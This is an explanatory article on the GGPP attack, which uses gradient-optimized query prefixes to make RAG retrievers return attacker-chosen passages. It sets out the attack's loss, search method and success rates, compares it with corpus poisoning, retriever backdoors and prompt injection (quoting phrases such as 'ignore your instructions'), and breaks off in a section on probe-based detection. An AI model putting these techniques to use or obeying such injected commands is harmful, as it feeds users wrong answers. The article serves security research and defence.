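# Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP): steering retrieval in RAG systems with short query prefixes

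## What is GGPP, and how does it differ from other attacks on RAG?

Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP) is an attack on language models that look things up before they answer. The attacker puts a short string of tokens (the word fragments that models read) in front of a user's question. This prefix is meant to make the system's search component fetch a wrong passage that the attacker has chosen instead of the correct one. The language model then receives the wrong passage as context for its answer. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack and a detector for it at the KDD conference in *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*.

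GGPP changes only the question and leaves the document collection, the search component and the language model unaltered. Most published attacks on RAG systems instead plant false documents without changing the question.

### From question to answer

GGPP attacks retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model as context for its answer. People build RAG systems because a model's own knowledge ends with its training data, and a model that lacks a fact will often make one up. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits the process into two steps, retrieval and generation.

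Retrieval starts before anyone asks anything. An embedding model turns each passage in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that similar texts lie close together. When a question comes in, the same model (or a partner that its makers trained alongside it) turns the question into an embedding too. The retriever then gives every passage *d* a score for the question *q*:

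score(*q*, *d*) = sim(E(*q*), E(*d*))

Here E stands for the embedding and sim for a measure of closeness. This is often the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated as arrows in a space of many dimensions. A search component that scores passages this way is called a dense retriever. It returns the k highest-scoring passages, known as the top-k, where k is usually small, such as 5.

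For the generation step, the software puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model answers from that.

The passages are embedded before the question arrives, so changing the question changes only the question's own embedding. The retriever scores every passage by comparing it with that embedding, so every score changes. A prefix that moves the question's embedding far enough in the right direction will put a different passage at the top of the ranking.

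In one example from Hu and colleagues, the question is about the chemist Richard R. Ernst and the Nobel Prize. With the prefix added to the question, the retriever returns a passage about Ernst Otto Fischer, another chemist who won a Nobel Prize. Fischer won in 1973 and Ernst in 1991, so a model that took the date from this passage would be eighteen years off, even though the passage is accurate. The two passages share a name, a field and a prize, so their embeddings are probably close. That should make this an easier case than steering the retriever to an unrelated subject.

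The general idea is older than RAG. In computer vision, attackers alter an image in ways that people cannot see but that cause a neural network to misclassify it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) puts gradient-optimized changes to queries and documents in the same family. Unlike the changes to images, GGPP's prefix is visible to anyone who looks at the final query.

### What the attacker needs

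The attacker must know the question, the original passage and the target passage. The original passage is the one the retriever returns for the unaltered question, and it is normally the correct one. The target passage is the wrong one that the attacker wants the retriever to return instead.

The attacker also needs gradients of the embedding model, which show how a small change to each input token would shift the question's embedding. The attacker uses them to choose which replacement tokens to try. GGPP therefore requires white-box access to the embedding model, meaning access to its parameters and gradients. The language model that writes the answer can remain a black box, with neither available to the attacker.

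This requirement limits the attack, but many RAG systems would meet it because they use an embedding model that anyone can download. An attacker who knows which model a system uses can compute gradients on a private copy. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, NVIDIA's RAG framework, whose default retriever is publicly available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

The attacker does not need the rest of the collection or the ability to change it. Leaving the collection unchanged makes the attack easier but also limits it. Someone who can write new documents can make the system assert nearly anything, whereas a GGPP attacker has to choose among the wrong passages already in the collection. Vetting documents or checking where they came from does not help the collection's owner, because there is no bad document to find. Later papers are sometimes unclear about this. *PR-Attack*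 (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) describes GGPP as a way to steer the retriever towards poisoned texts, but the collection is clean in the setting of Hu and colleagues.

### Where else an attacker can act

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 64 attack papers by where the attacker first intervenes. In 42, the attacker poisons the document collection. Another 16 cover extracting private content from it, and one uses instructions in retrieved text. Only five manipulate retrieval itself, by altering the query or the retriever, and the survey uses GGPP as the representative example of this group.

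The figures describe a curated selection, which experts cut down from 552 eligible works on attacks, defenses and evaluation. A paper whose attacker both plants documents and alters the query is counted once, usually under poisoning, so changes to the query are more common in this literature than the figure of five suggests. Most of these changes accompany planted documents, so GGPP is unusual in altering the query without planting any.

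Corpus poisoning means inserting malicious passages into the collection that a RAG system searches. In the PoisonedRAG attack of Zou and colleagues, the attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages designed to rank in the top k for that question and lead the model to the false answer. The attacker does not have to read the collection or query the language model, but must be able to add text to the collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia, hosting a website that the system's crawler will visit, or using insider access to company files. With five planted passages per question among about 2.7 million clean ones, the model gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer to 97% of the attacked questions from the Natural Questions dataset, even though the attacker had no access to the retriever. The effect lasts until someone removes the passages, and it affects everyone who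 asks the question.

GGPP does only the first of these two jobs. Its target passage is ordinary text that nobody wrote to mislead a model. Whether the model then repeats the passage's content is a separate matter.

GGPP changes the query, so its effect lasts for a single request, and retrieval returns to normal once the prefix is removed. The most similar attack is *RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025), which targets coding assistants. It inserts invisible Unicode characters into the query, a malicious code snippet, or both. RAG-Pull needs no gradients, only black-box access to the similarity scores. An evolutionary search tries many insertions and keeps those that bring the query's embedding closer to the malicious snippet and further from the proper one. The malicious snippet must be in the collection, where it stays until someone deletes it, while changes to the query last for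 one request, as in GGPP.

Stambolic and colleagues found that the success of altering only the query varied greatly. It brought the malicious snippet to first place 99.58% of the time on a set of Java tasks, but 3.91% of the time on one set of Python tasks. They are unsure why, and suggest among other things that the Java queries were shorter and more uniform. They also conclude that altering the query works consistently better than altering the snippet, because a changed query becomes less similar to all the competing documents, whereas a changed snippet still has to outscore documents whose scores stay the same. This explanation is plausible and applies to GGPP too, but "consistently" is too strong, because altering the snippet worked better for two of the six malicious snippets, at success rates of around 3% or less.

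The Java test also shows that a malicious snippet can often be retrieved without appearing in the model's output. When the system retrieved only one snippet, the malicious code appeared in the output in 62.76% of cases. When it retrieved three, the malicious snippet was among them 99.58% of the time, but its code appeared in the output in only 3.35% of cases because the model mostly copied a better snippet instead.

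*AIP* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses instructional prompts, the reusable templates that people put around their questions to get better answers. The attacker publishes a template that reads well and is helpful, and also plants documents whose wording matches it. In one example, the template contains a request for cost-effective medicines, and the planted document promotes doxycycline for parasitic infections in similar phrases. With five planted documents, answer success rates were between 91.66% and 95.23% on three collections. The attack lasts as long as people keep using the template and the documents stay in place. Xu and colleagues classify it as poisoning because it relies on planted documents.

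An attacker can also supply the retriever itself. In TrojanRAG, by Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), the attacker trains a retriever to connect certain triggers with planted texts, then offers both for download. A trigger may be a rare string such as "cf" or an everyday phrase such as "Can you tell me?", which users will type without knowing what it does. This demands more of the attacker than GGPP does, because they must train a retriever and get people to install it. The backdoor lasts as long as people use that retriever with its planted texts, and the retriever behaves normally on questions without a trigger.

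**Instructions inside retrieved text.** RAG software automatically inserts retrieved documents into the prompt, and a model may follow commands in them as if they came from the user or the system's operator. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists leaked system prompts and unauthorized use of tools among the possible results. The attacker has to put a document with such commands somewhere the system will read it, and the document has to rank high enough for the retriever to return it. The document remains a threat until someone removes it. GGPP contains no commands to the model, so a filter that looks for phrases like "ignore your instructions" would find none in the prefix or the passage.

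### How would the prefix get into someone else's question?

Hu and colleagues do not describe a way. They start from a question that already has the prefix on it.

In the simplest case, the attacker and the user are the same person. *EmoRAG* (2025), which describes an attack that uses emoticons as triggers for planted texts, includes a scenario in which the attacker queries the system directly. With GGPP, this is a reasonable way to test how robust a retriever is, but it has little point as an attack unless someone else relies on the output, because the attacker is the one who receives the wrong passage.

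Chaturvedi and colleagues make a general version of this objection. They argue that manipulating user queries is often infeasible because the inputs are fixed or protected, and that attackers rarely control what users type in deployed systems. They assert this without measuring it. The objection fits GGPP much better than it fits PoisonedRAG, which they cite as one of two examples of query manipulation even though it leaves the query unchanged.

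AIP is presented as an alternative that leaves the user's query unchanged, but the retriever embeds the template and the question together, so the text that reaches the embedding model changes, just as it does with GGPP. The difference is that in AIP the user adds the template willingly, having found it on GitHub, Reddit or Twitter. Jiao and colleagues rely on a similar route, in which an attacker supplies prompts through marketplaces such as PromptBase. In one scenario from *EmoRAG*, users copy the trigger emoticons from social media into their own questions.

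Other proposals put the attacker between the user and the RAG system. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PIDP-Attack*, mention a compromised client plugin, a reverse proxy (a server that passes requests on to the system behind it) and middleware that logs or rewrites requests. They concede that stripping anomalous additions from the query would weaken the attack. Stambolic and colleagues imagine a prompt-engineering website that polishes a user's rough query and inserts invisible characters before returning it.

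All of these routes are assumptions in a threat model. The experiments start with the query already altered, so they don't measure how hard it is to deliver the altered query. Still, the routes are ordinary enough that it seems fair to call delivery "often infeasible" but not impossible.

GGPP's prefix is meant for one known question, but a shared template is finished before the user types anything. Templates would therefore work only where the attacker can predict the question, for example on a help page that offers standard questions. Plugins, proxies and middleware receive the question, but an attacker using them would have to find a prefix while the user waits or keep a stock of prefixes for expected questions. An attacker who controls a proxy can often also see the answer on its way back and could simply rewrite it. The prefix's one advantage over a forged answer would then be that,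 if the system cites its sources, a user who checks the citation will find a genuine document.

The prompt-engineering website is probably the best match. It receives the question, has a reason to return it altered, and never receives the answer, so steering retrieval is about the most it can do. But the user would see GGPP's extra tokens in the returned query. RAG-Pull avoids this problem by using invisible characters.

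## How does GGPP find a prefix that changes what is retrieved?

GGPP searches for a prefix that moves the target passage into the top-k results, ideally to first place, and pushes the original passage out. If the original stays, the language model still has the correct passage in its context and may answer from it.

The search is much harder when the prefix must also push the original passage out of the top 10, because far fewer prefixes will achieve both goals than either one alone. The query still contains the user's exact question, which the original passage normally matches best. At least ten other passages have to outscore the original before it leaves the top 10, so raising the target's rank is not enough. The two goals can also conflict. The passages about Ernst and Fischer are so similar that a prefix that moves the query closer to the Fischer passage may well keep it close to the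 Ernst one.

### Why a few tokens can move an embedding

Hu and colleagues used three general-purpose language models, GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, as embedding models. Each model's last layer produces one vector per token, and the embedding of a text is the average of those vectors. A five-token prefix added to a 20-token question therefore supplies a fifth of the vectors in the average.

The prefix also has an indirect effect through the question's own words. These models process text from left to right, and each token's vector depends on the tokens before it, so a prefix changes the vector of every word in the question. The same string placed at the end would leave those vectors unchanged.

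Other embedding models are also more sensitive to the start of a text. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted meaningless placeholder text into essays, reviews and Reddit posts. In models that encode word order the same way as GPT-J, Mistral and Qwen, inserting text equal to 20% of the content at the beginning reduced the embedding's cosine similarity to the original to 0.819, compared with 0.968 at the end. Those texts were mostly much longer than a question, and the insertions moved the embedding in no particular direction, whereas GGPP has to move it towards one chosen passage.

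### The loss function

The search needs a single number that falls as the query gets closer to what the attacker wants. This number is the loss, and one version of it uses cosines:

L = 1 − cos(e′, M(a‖u)) + λ · cos(e, M(a‖u))

Here *u* is the user's question, *a* is the prefix, and *a*‖*u* is the prefix followed by the question. M is the embedding model, so M(*a*‖*u*) is the embedding of the altered query. The target passage has embedding e′, and the original passage has embedding e. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much moving away from the original counts relative to moving toward the target, and is 1 by default.

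A two-dimensional example shows how this works, although real embeddings have thousands of dimensions. The target is at e′ = (1, 0), the original is at e = (0, 1), and λ = 1. The unaltered question lies near the original, at about (0.20, 0.98). Its cosine is 0.20 with the target and 0.98 with the original, so the loss is 1 − 0.20 + 0.98 = 1.78. If a prefix moves the query to (0.80, 0.60), the loss falls to 1 − 0.80 + 0.60 = 0.80, and the target scores higher than the original.

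That still does not guarantee success. Suppose the collection also holds a passage at (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the other two. Its cosine with the altered query is about 0.99, so it ranks first, followed by the target and then the original. This can happen even as the loss falls, because the loss involves only the target and the original.

Hu and colleagues used the cosine loss for one of their four embedding models. For the other three, GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, they used mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two embeddings. They put each of these distances through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sigmoid of the distance to the target, plus λ times (1 − the sigmoid of the distance to the original).

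According to the first version of the GGPP paper, the sigmoid balances the two distances. A squared distance has no upper limit, so without the sigmoid, the search could keep lowering the loss by moving the query further from the original without getting near the target. The sigmoid flattens out at large distances, so the gains from moving away shrink. But it also flattens out when the target is distant, so a search that starts far from the target would get little guidance from that part of the loss.

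### How much weight should the original passage get?

Hu and colleagues tried three values of λ with Mistral-7B on their IMDB dataset of facts about people in film. The target reached the top 10 for 51.5% of questions at λ = 0.5, for 41.6% at the default of 1, and for 20.7% at 2.

The two-dimensional example suggests why a larger λ hurts. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at (0.71, −0.71), which is past the target on the side away from the original and has a cosine of only 0.71 with the target. That cosine drops to 0.45 with λ = 2 and rises to 0.89 with λ = 0.5. These figures don't carry over to the experiment, which used the squared-error loss, and a short prefix would rarely reach the lowest-loss point. But the trade-off is the same, since putting more weight on leaving the original puts less on reaching the target.

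The default λ was not the best choice for top-10 success rate, at least with one model on one dataset, but this does not make 0.5 the better setting overall. The measure counts the questions for which the target passage appeared in the top 10, whether or not the original passage was still there, so it almost inevitably favors a low λ. An attacker who needs the correct passage removed from the results might accept a lower success rate.

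### Where the search starts

Hu and colleagues fixed the prefix at five tokens. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000⁵, or about 3.4 × 10²², possible prefixes. Trying them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. Qwen-7B's vocabulary of 151,936 tokens allows more than two thousand times as many.

The search therefore needs a promising starting point, which GGPP takes from the target passage. Hu and colleagues call this initialization by token importance. They mask each word of the passage in turn, leaving the others in place, and measure the cosine distance between the embedding of the altered passage and that of the original. The farther masking a word moves the embedding, the higher the word ranks. The highest-ranked words, in order of rank, become the first prefix. This takes about one run of the embedding model per word, which is much less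 computation than the search that follows.

The idea is that words with a large effect on the passage's embedding will also pull the query's embedding towards it. This is plausible but rough. The ranking doesn't depend on the original passage, so "Nobel" might rank high in the passage about Fischer without helping to separate it from the one about Ernst. The later steps have to correct for that. The mask also adds some noise. None of the three general-purpose models learned a mask token in training, so the marker is an unfamiliar string that itself shifts the embedding. The ranking is probably still usable, since the same marker replaces each word in turn.

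Direct evidence that initialization helps is limited. Hu and colleagues plotted the straight-line distance between the query's embedding and the target's during the search, with and without initialization. With initialization, the distance fell faster and the search succeeded earlier. But the plot covers a single query, and they set λ to 0 for it, which removes the goal of pushing the original out. Measuring how much initialization helps on average would require success rates over many questions, such as those they report for GGPP against an older search method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

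*Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe et al., 2023) provides better support for starting from an informed guess. It used GCG to look for garbled prompts that have nearly the same effect on a model's output as a normal prompt. The search was run twice for each of 100 prompts, once from arbitrary tokens and once from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt. Starting from the guess produced the closer match for 90% of the prompts, and the search improved on the guess itself for 92%. The size of the benefit may be quite different for GGPP, because these guesses were whole sentences and the loss measured the model's output, not its embeddings.

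### How the search swaps tokens

GGPP then searches for a better prefix by replacing tokens in the starting one. It can't use ordinary gradient descent on the tokens, because that method makes many tiny adjustments and a token can only be swapped for a different one. Attacks on images don't have this problem, since an attacker can make a pixel slightly darker.

The way round this lies in how a model reads a token. It looks the token up in a large table with one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, one can get the same row by multiplying the table by a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else. A lookup has no gradient, but a multiplication does. One backward pass through the model then yields, for each position in the prefix, a number for every token in the vocabulary. If *g* stands for these numbers, replacing token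 *v* with token *w* should change the loss by about

g(*w*) − g(*v*)

The most promising replacements are therefore the tokens with the most negative *g*. One forward and one backward pass give estimates for all of the roughly 160,000 single-token swaps in a five-token prefix.

These estimates are only accurate enough to draw up a shortlist. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but a swap is a jump from one token to another. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) calls the gradient "by no means an accurate estimation of the resulting loss". So the search picks replacements from the shortlist at random, runs the model on each resulting prefix, and computes the real loss.

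GGPP keeps a swap only if the new prefix has a lower loss than the best so far. The loss therefore never rises, but the search can get stuck at a prefix that no swap on the shortlist improves, even if a much better prefix exists.

Hu and colleagues also describe the step in words as adjusting the coordinates of the query's embedding one at a time, but in their pseudocode the search swaps tokens, which changes the embedding. Nobody can adjust the coordinates directly in a system that accepts only text.

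The search ends when the target passage is in the top-k and the original is not. An attacker can compute the loss with only the two passages and the embedding model, but checking the top-k also requires knowing how the other passages rank. An attacker who can query the system and see its sources could check the top-k directly. Without that access, the attacker can verify that the target outscores the original, but has to guess whether some other passage outscores both.

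The loss depends on the exact text given to the embedding model, so changing that text can make a finished prefix less effective. Hu and colleagues found that prefixes worked less often when the prompt also contained an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. They got around this by including the instruction during the search, so that the new prefix was fitted to the question and the instruction together. An attacker would have to know or guess the instruction to do the same.

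### What comes from GCG and what is new

GGPP takes its method of shortlisting and swapping tokens from GCG, which *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced for jailbreaking, or getting a chat model to comply with requests it should refuse. GCG adds a string after the request and searches for the one that makes the model most likely to begin its reply with a phrase of agreement. In that paper's main comparison, the string had 20 tokens and the search ran for 500 steps. Each step shortlisted 256 replacements per position and tested 512 swaps drawn from those lists.

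GCG is a small change to an earlier method, AutoPrompt. It considers all positions at once, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of tests per step, GCG got the model Vicuna-7B to produce an exact harmful string in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for AutoPrompt. Both use the one-hot gradient from HotFlip, an even older method. *SNAPRAG* (2026), a newer attack on RAG, adapts this gradient to push queries away from passages that the attacker has already extracted.

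GGPP differs from GCG mainly in its loss, which depends on where a query's embedding lies relative to the embeddings of passages, rather than on the words a model will write. GGPP's search therefore never has to generate text. It also starts differently from GCG, which normally begins with arbitrary tokens. According to Hu and colleagues, applying GCG directly to this problem mostly produces a prefix that fails to bring the query near the target.

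The searches also differ in smaller ways. GCG changes one token per candidate, whereas GGPP's pseudocode goes through subsets of positions and can change several tokens together. GCG also moves to the best candidate in each batch even when it is worse than the current string, so it can escape some dead ends where GGPP's stricter rule would leave it stuck. Since GGPP has only five positions to fill, changing several at once may partly compensate for the stricter rule.

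## How often does GGPP work, in the original tests and in later ones?

GGPP's retrieval success rate is the share of attacked questions for which the target passage reaches the top 1 or top 10. It varies greatly with the embedding model and the collection. The figures below come from Hu and colleagues and from *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025), which reran GGPP as a baseline for its own attack.

| Test | Embedding model | Collection | Target ranked first | Target in top 10 |
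|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-J-6B | IMDB | 68.4% | 88.6% |
| Hu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Basketball | 11.3% | 29.6% |
| Wang and Yu | BERT | SciFact | 14.6% | 45.8% |
| Wang and Yu | BERT | FiQA | 10.5% | 48.0% |
| Wang and Yu | BERT | FEVER | 12.2% | 54.5% |
| Wang and Yu | BERT | MS MARCO | 83.0% | 100% |

All of these figures measure which passage the retriever returned. Fewer tests measured the language model's answers, and most of those tested something other than GGPP.

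### The original tests

Hu and colleagues used four datasets of 1,000 entries each. They generated the entries from templates, so those within a dataset follow the same pattern. They attacked only the questions for which the retriever had already found the correct passage. This filter is sensible because it avoids counting retrievals that would have failed anyway as successful attacks, but it means the percentages apply only to questions the retriever originally got right.

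Before any attack, GPT-J found the correct passage for only 51.5% of the IMDB questions. The 88.6% success rate in the table covers only those questions, so GGPP succeeded on about 46% of all IMDB questions. Few people would deploy a search component that misses half the questions in a collection this small. GPT-J was trained to predict the next word, and its embeddings were not tuned for search. If the correct passage barely outscores its neighbors, a small change to the query is enough to reorder them. The high success rate may be due as much to a weak retriever as to a strong attack. A weak retriever can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mistral-7B has no retrieval training either and GGPP did far worse against it.

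The fourth embedding model, Salesforce's *SFR-Embedding-Mistral*, is a more realistic test because it is the only one whose makers trained it for retrieval. Its training data included question-answering, fact-checking and search data. In February 2024 it ranked first among more than 150 models on MTEB, a standard benchmark for embeddings. GGPP brought the target passage into its top 10 for 19.8% to 71.6% of questions, depending on the dataset. For Mistral-7B, the general-purpose model it is based on, the rate was 41.6% on IMDB and 29.6% on basketball. Training for retrieval evidently did not protect the model reliably, though the comparison is rough because the filter left each model with a different set of questions.

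Hu and colleagues call this model "encoder-based", which looks like a mistake. Salesforce built it by further training E5-mistral-7b-instruct, which is itself a trained version of Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues class Mistral-7B as a decoder, meaning that it reads text from left to right rather than in both directions as an encoder does. The model card for FuriosaAI's repackaged copy of E5-mistral-7b-instruct also describes Mistral-7B as a "decoder backbone". The BERT figures are therefore the only ones in the table that show how GGPP fares against an encoder.

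The parent model also differs from the three general-purpose ones in using the last token's vector as the embedding instead of an average over all tokens. If Hu and colleagues used the Salesforce model in the same way, the prefix could affect the embedding only through its influence on the last token. A top-10 rate of up to 71.6% would then mean that this indirect influence can be enough to steer retrieval.

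One published example raises a doubt about the filter. The question is about Fred Astaire, but the passage that Hu and colleagues show as the original is about Randolph Scott, another film actor. The retriever had already returned the wrong passage before the attack, so the prefix replaced one wrong passage with another. One example doesn't show how many such questions were counted in the success rates, but it does mean that the "original passage" may not always have been the correct one in these tests.

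Collection size also matters. A target passage has to outscore at most about a thousand others here, compared with 2.7 million in the Natural Questions collection that Zou and colleagues used for PoisonedRAG. In a larger collection, more passages lie close to any given point, so more can outrank the target. But the attacker also has more wrong passages to choose from and may find one already near the question. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for GGPP.

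Hu and colleagues also compared GGPP with two older search methods: GCG, from which GGPP takes its token swaps, and Universal Adversarial Triggers, which looks for one string that misleads a model on many inputs. GGPP succeeded more often than either, as one would expect, since neither was designed to bring a query close to a chosen passage. The comparison supports using a method built for that purpose, but doesn't show how much of the gain came from the loss, the starting prefix or the search.

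### The DeRAG rerun

Wang and Yu wanted to show that an attacker can steer retrieval without gradients. DeRAG adds up to five tokens to the end of the question and chooses them by differential evolution, a search method that maintains a population of candidates and combines them to get better ones. To improve a candidate, the search picks three others, *a*, *b* and *c*, and computes

*m* = *a* + F(*b* − *c*)

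The arithmetic works on numbers that represent the tokens, such as their embeddings, and F sets the size of the step. The search rounds each result to the nearest real token, then mixes *m* with the current candidate position by position. It keeps the mixture if its loss is no higher than the current candidate's. The loss for a suffix *s* is

L(*s*) = max(0, τₖ − sim(*q*‖*s*, *t*))

Here *q*‖*s* is the question followed by the suffix, *t* is the target passage, and τₖ is the score of the passage currently ranked *k*-th. Unlike GGPP's loss, this loss is guaranteed to reach zero exactly when the target is in the top *k*.

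The guarantee holds only if the attacker knows the score of the passage in place k, which many RAG systems never show to their users. "Black-box" here means that the attacker needs no gradients, which is a much weaker claim than needing only the system's answers. The search also takes many attempts. The version that lengthens the suffix one token at a time averaged between 496 and 3,403 steps per question, depending on the dataset.

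For their comparison with GGPP, Wang and Yu sampled 1,000 documents and 100 questions from each of four public datasets: SciFact (scientific claims), FiQA (financial questions), FEVER (general factual claims), and MS MARCO (web searches). GGPP put the target passage first for 10.5% to 14.6% of questions on the first three datasets and for 83% on MS MARCO.

As a baseline for that last figure, random suffixes brought the target to first place for 34% of MS MARCO questions and into the top 10 for 76%. On the other three datasets, they brought it to first place at most 1.1% of the time. A random string should very rarely lift one chosen wrong passage above 999 others, so something about the MS MARCO sample made it unusually easy to disturb. Wang and Yu suggest that the collection was small and repetitive. The random method also averaged 20 to 44 iterations, so it probably had many tries at each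 question.

On the three harder datasets, GGPP's top-10 rate was still 34 to 39 percentage points higher than that of random suffixes. This is good evidence that optimizing the tokens helps steer retrieval, and it comes from people with no stake in GGPP's success.

It is less clear whether DeRAG is better than GGPP. DeRAG's best version put the target first 2 to 6 points more often on the three harder datasets, but with about 100 questions per dataset, gaps of that size could easily be chance. Wang and Yu write that this version has the highest success rate on every dataset, but their own results contradict this. GGPP put the target first far more often on MS MARCO (83% to 57%) and put it in the top 10 slightly more often on FEVER.

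The rerun is only a rough indication for two other reasons. Its retriever was BERT-base-uncased, a general-purpose encoder from 2018 that had not been trained for retrieval, so the test has much the same weakness as the GPT-J test. The results heading also describes additions at the end of the query, so GGPP's tokens may have come after the question instead of before it.

On FEVER, GGPP has a top-10 rate of 54.5% and a top-20 rate of 40.8%, which is impossible for a single set of results because any passage in the top 10 is also in the top 20. The rates correspond to 54 of 99 questions and 40 of 98, which suggests that Wang and Yu ran a separate search for each cutoff, on slightly different questions. Separate searches could produce these figures, but reaching the top 20 is easier, so its rate should not be so much lower. The rate for random suffixes on MS MARCO also drops between the two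 cutoffs, but by less, from 76% to 71%.

The rates also depend on how thorough the search is. In the main comparison, DeRAG's best version put the target first for 12.6% of FiQA questions. In another experiment on the same dataset, with suffixes of one to five tokens and first place as the only goal, DeRAG succeeded for 31 of 100. GGPP's low first-place rates may also reflect the settings of the rerun, and a more thorough search might raise them.

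That second experiment also tried putting the tokens at the front of the question. Prefixes worked for 31 of the FiQA questions too, but not for all the same ones. At least one of the two positions worked for 45 questions, so an attacker who can use either has a noticeably better chance.

### From the wrong passage to a wrong answer

Even when the retriever returns the target passage, the user may not get a wrong answer. In one of DeRAG's successful examples, the query is a claim about Steve Buscemi's film *Trees Lounge* and the retriever returns a passage about a village in Kerala. This counts as a full success for retrieval, but the passage contains nothing that resembles an answer. A language model might ignore it, use another passage, or output "I don't know."

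Hu and colleagues describe GGPP as steering models to wrong answers, but their main success rates count retrieved passages. They tested answer manipulation separately, using 300 items about celebrities and no retrieval. That test shows that added tokens can change a model's output, but it can't show how often a model repeats a wrong passage that was retrieved for it. The same test found that an instruction to ignore irrelevant text makes a prefix less effective, so that finding applies to answers and not to retrieval.

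Wang and Yu measured answers after steering, using their own suffixes instead of GGPP's prefixes. They took 500 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, SQuAD and NQ-Open, and tried to get an unrelated passage into the ten given to the language model. The share of exactly correct answers fell from 32.2% to 23.6% on SQuAD and from 78.2% to 66.6% on NQ-Open. These figures include the questions for which the steering failed.

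On NQ-Open, the unrelated passage reached the top 10 for 99.8% of questions, but the model still gave the exact correct answer to two thirds of the questions. The other nine passages probably included the correct one or another useful one.

Rank mattered more on SQuAD. Accuracy was 16.2% when the unrelated passage was in the top 10 but not first, and 5.3% when it was first. Some of that gap may come from the questions, since those that are easiest to steer may also be harder to answer. The experiment measures how many correct answers are lost, but an attacker who wants one particular false answer has a harder task.

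### Why the published answer success rates are higher

Two later papers report an answer success rate for GGPP, which is the share of attacked questions for which the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Both rates are high, but the collections in both experiments contained poisoned passages.

Jiao and colleagues report success rates of 66% to 85% for GGPP across six language models and three datasets. They used Contriever to retrieve five passages per question and allowed one poisoned text for each. They say GGPP relies solely on this text to make the model produce the wrong answer.

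Their results for PoisonedRAG help show how much the prefix contributed, because that attack plants text without changing the question. Averaged over all models and datasets, PoisonedRAG's answer success rate was 71% and GGPP's was 77%. If the two attacks used similar poisoned texts, the prefix added about six percentage points.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GGPP's answer success rate ranged from 60% to 100% across eight language models and three datasets. An overview table in *PIDP-Attack* lists GGPP as leaving the collection unchanged, which is true of the original attack. But the paper's table of experimental settings includes poisoned passages tailored to each question, and the retrieval results show how many of these passages reached the model.

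This time the prefix seems to have made the attack less effective. GGPP averaged 83%, compared with 92% for PoisonedRAG. On MS MARCO, PoisonedRAG's passages filled 88% of the five places in the model's context, and GGPP's filled 60%. This is probably because PoisonedRAG's passages begin with the user's exact question. The unaltered question already matches them about as well as any text could, so extra tokens mostly move the query away from them. The prefix also had less to add because there were five planted passages per question, while Jiao and colleagues allowed only one.

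These rates are valid for a combined attack, but they don't measure how well GGPP works on a clean collection. A poisoned passage answers the user's question with the attacker's false claim, which a model that relies on its context will naturally repeat. GGPP's usual target is an accurate passage about something else, which produces a wrong answer only if the model confuses the two subjects.

### What happened when the collection was clean

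Wang and colleagues also ran a test without any poisoned passages, which is a closer comparison with GGPP. They appended a fixed text to each user's question. The text contained a statement that the task was complete, a command to ignore previous instructions, and a different question chosen by the attacker. The retriever then searched the clean collection with the whole altered query.

The measure of success was loose, since a response counted if it contained either the chosen wrong answer or any significant word from the attacker's question. By this measure, Llama-3.1-8B changed topic for 90% of queries on Natural Questions and 98% on HotpotQA, but for only 15% on MS MARCO. Qwen2-7B ranged from 41% to 96%, while Qwen2.5-7B never exceeded 2%. Altering the query can clearly redirect some models, but it is hard to predict which ones or on what data.

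Models gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer much less often. Wang and colleagues give no table of exact rates for this test, but say that success under strict matching often fell to "near-zero". The reason is clear from one of their MS MARCO targets, where the attacker's question was about the date of Groundhog Day and the chosen wrong answer was March 15, but a clean collection would support the correct date, February 2. A model that abandoned the user's question and correctly replied that Groundhog Day is on February 2 would still count as a success on the loose measure.

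The overview table in *PIDP-Attack* obscures this difference. It lists an average success rate of 45.8% for the clean test next to strict answer success rates for other attacks, including GGPP. But 45.8% is the average of the nine loose rates, so it mostly reflects changes of topic.

The clean test is still an imperfect guide to GGPP because its added text gives the model an explicit command and a new question. A GGPP prefix contains neither and has to influence the answer through the retrieved passage. GGPP should therefore be worse at changing the topic, but it might be better at producing a chosen wrong answer, because the attacker can target a passage that is true but wrong for the user's question, such as one giving Fischer's Nobel year when the user asked about Ernst's. How often the model would give the wrong answer depends on how closely the target passage resembles the right one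 and on whether the right one is still in the context.

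## Can the model's activations reveal the prefix?

Hu and colleagues could usually detect a GGPP prefix from the embedding model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on these activations to distinguish a question with a GGPP prefix from the same question with a harmless prefix. But the test was small and all its harmless queries were of one unusual kind, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use is unknown.

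A probe can detect the prefix before the language model receives any passage, so its success doesn't depend on whether the model would have repeated the wrong passage.

### What the prefix changes inside the model

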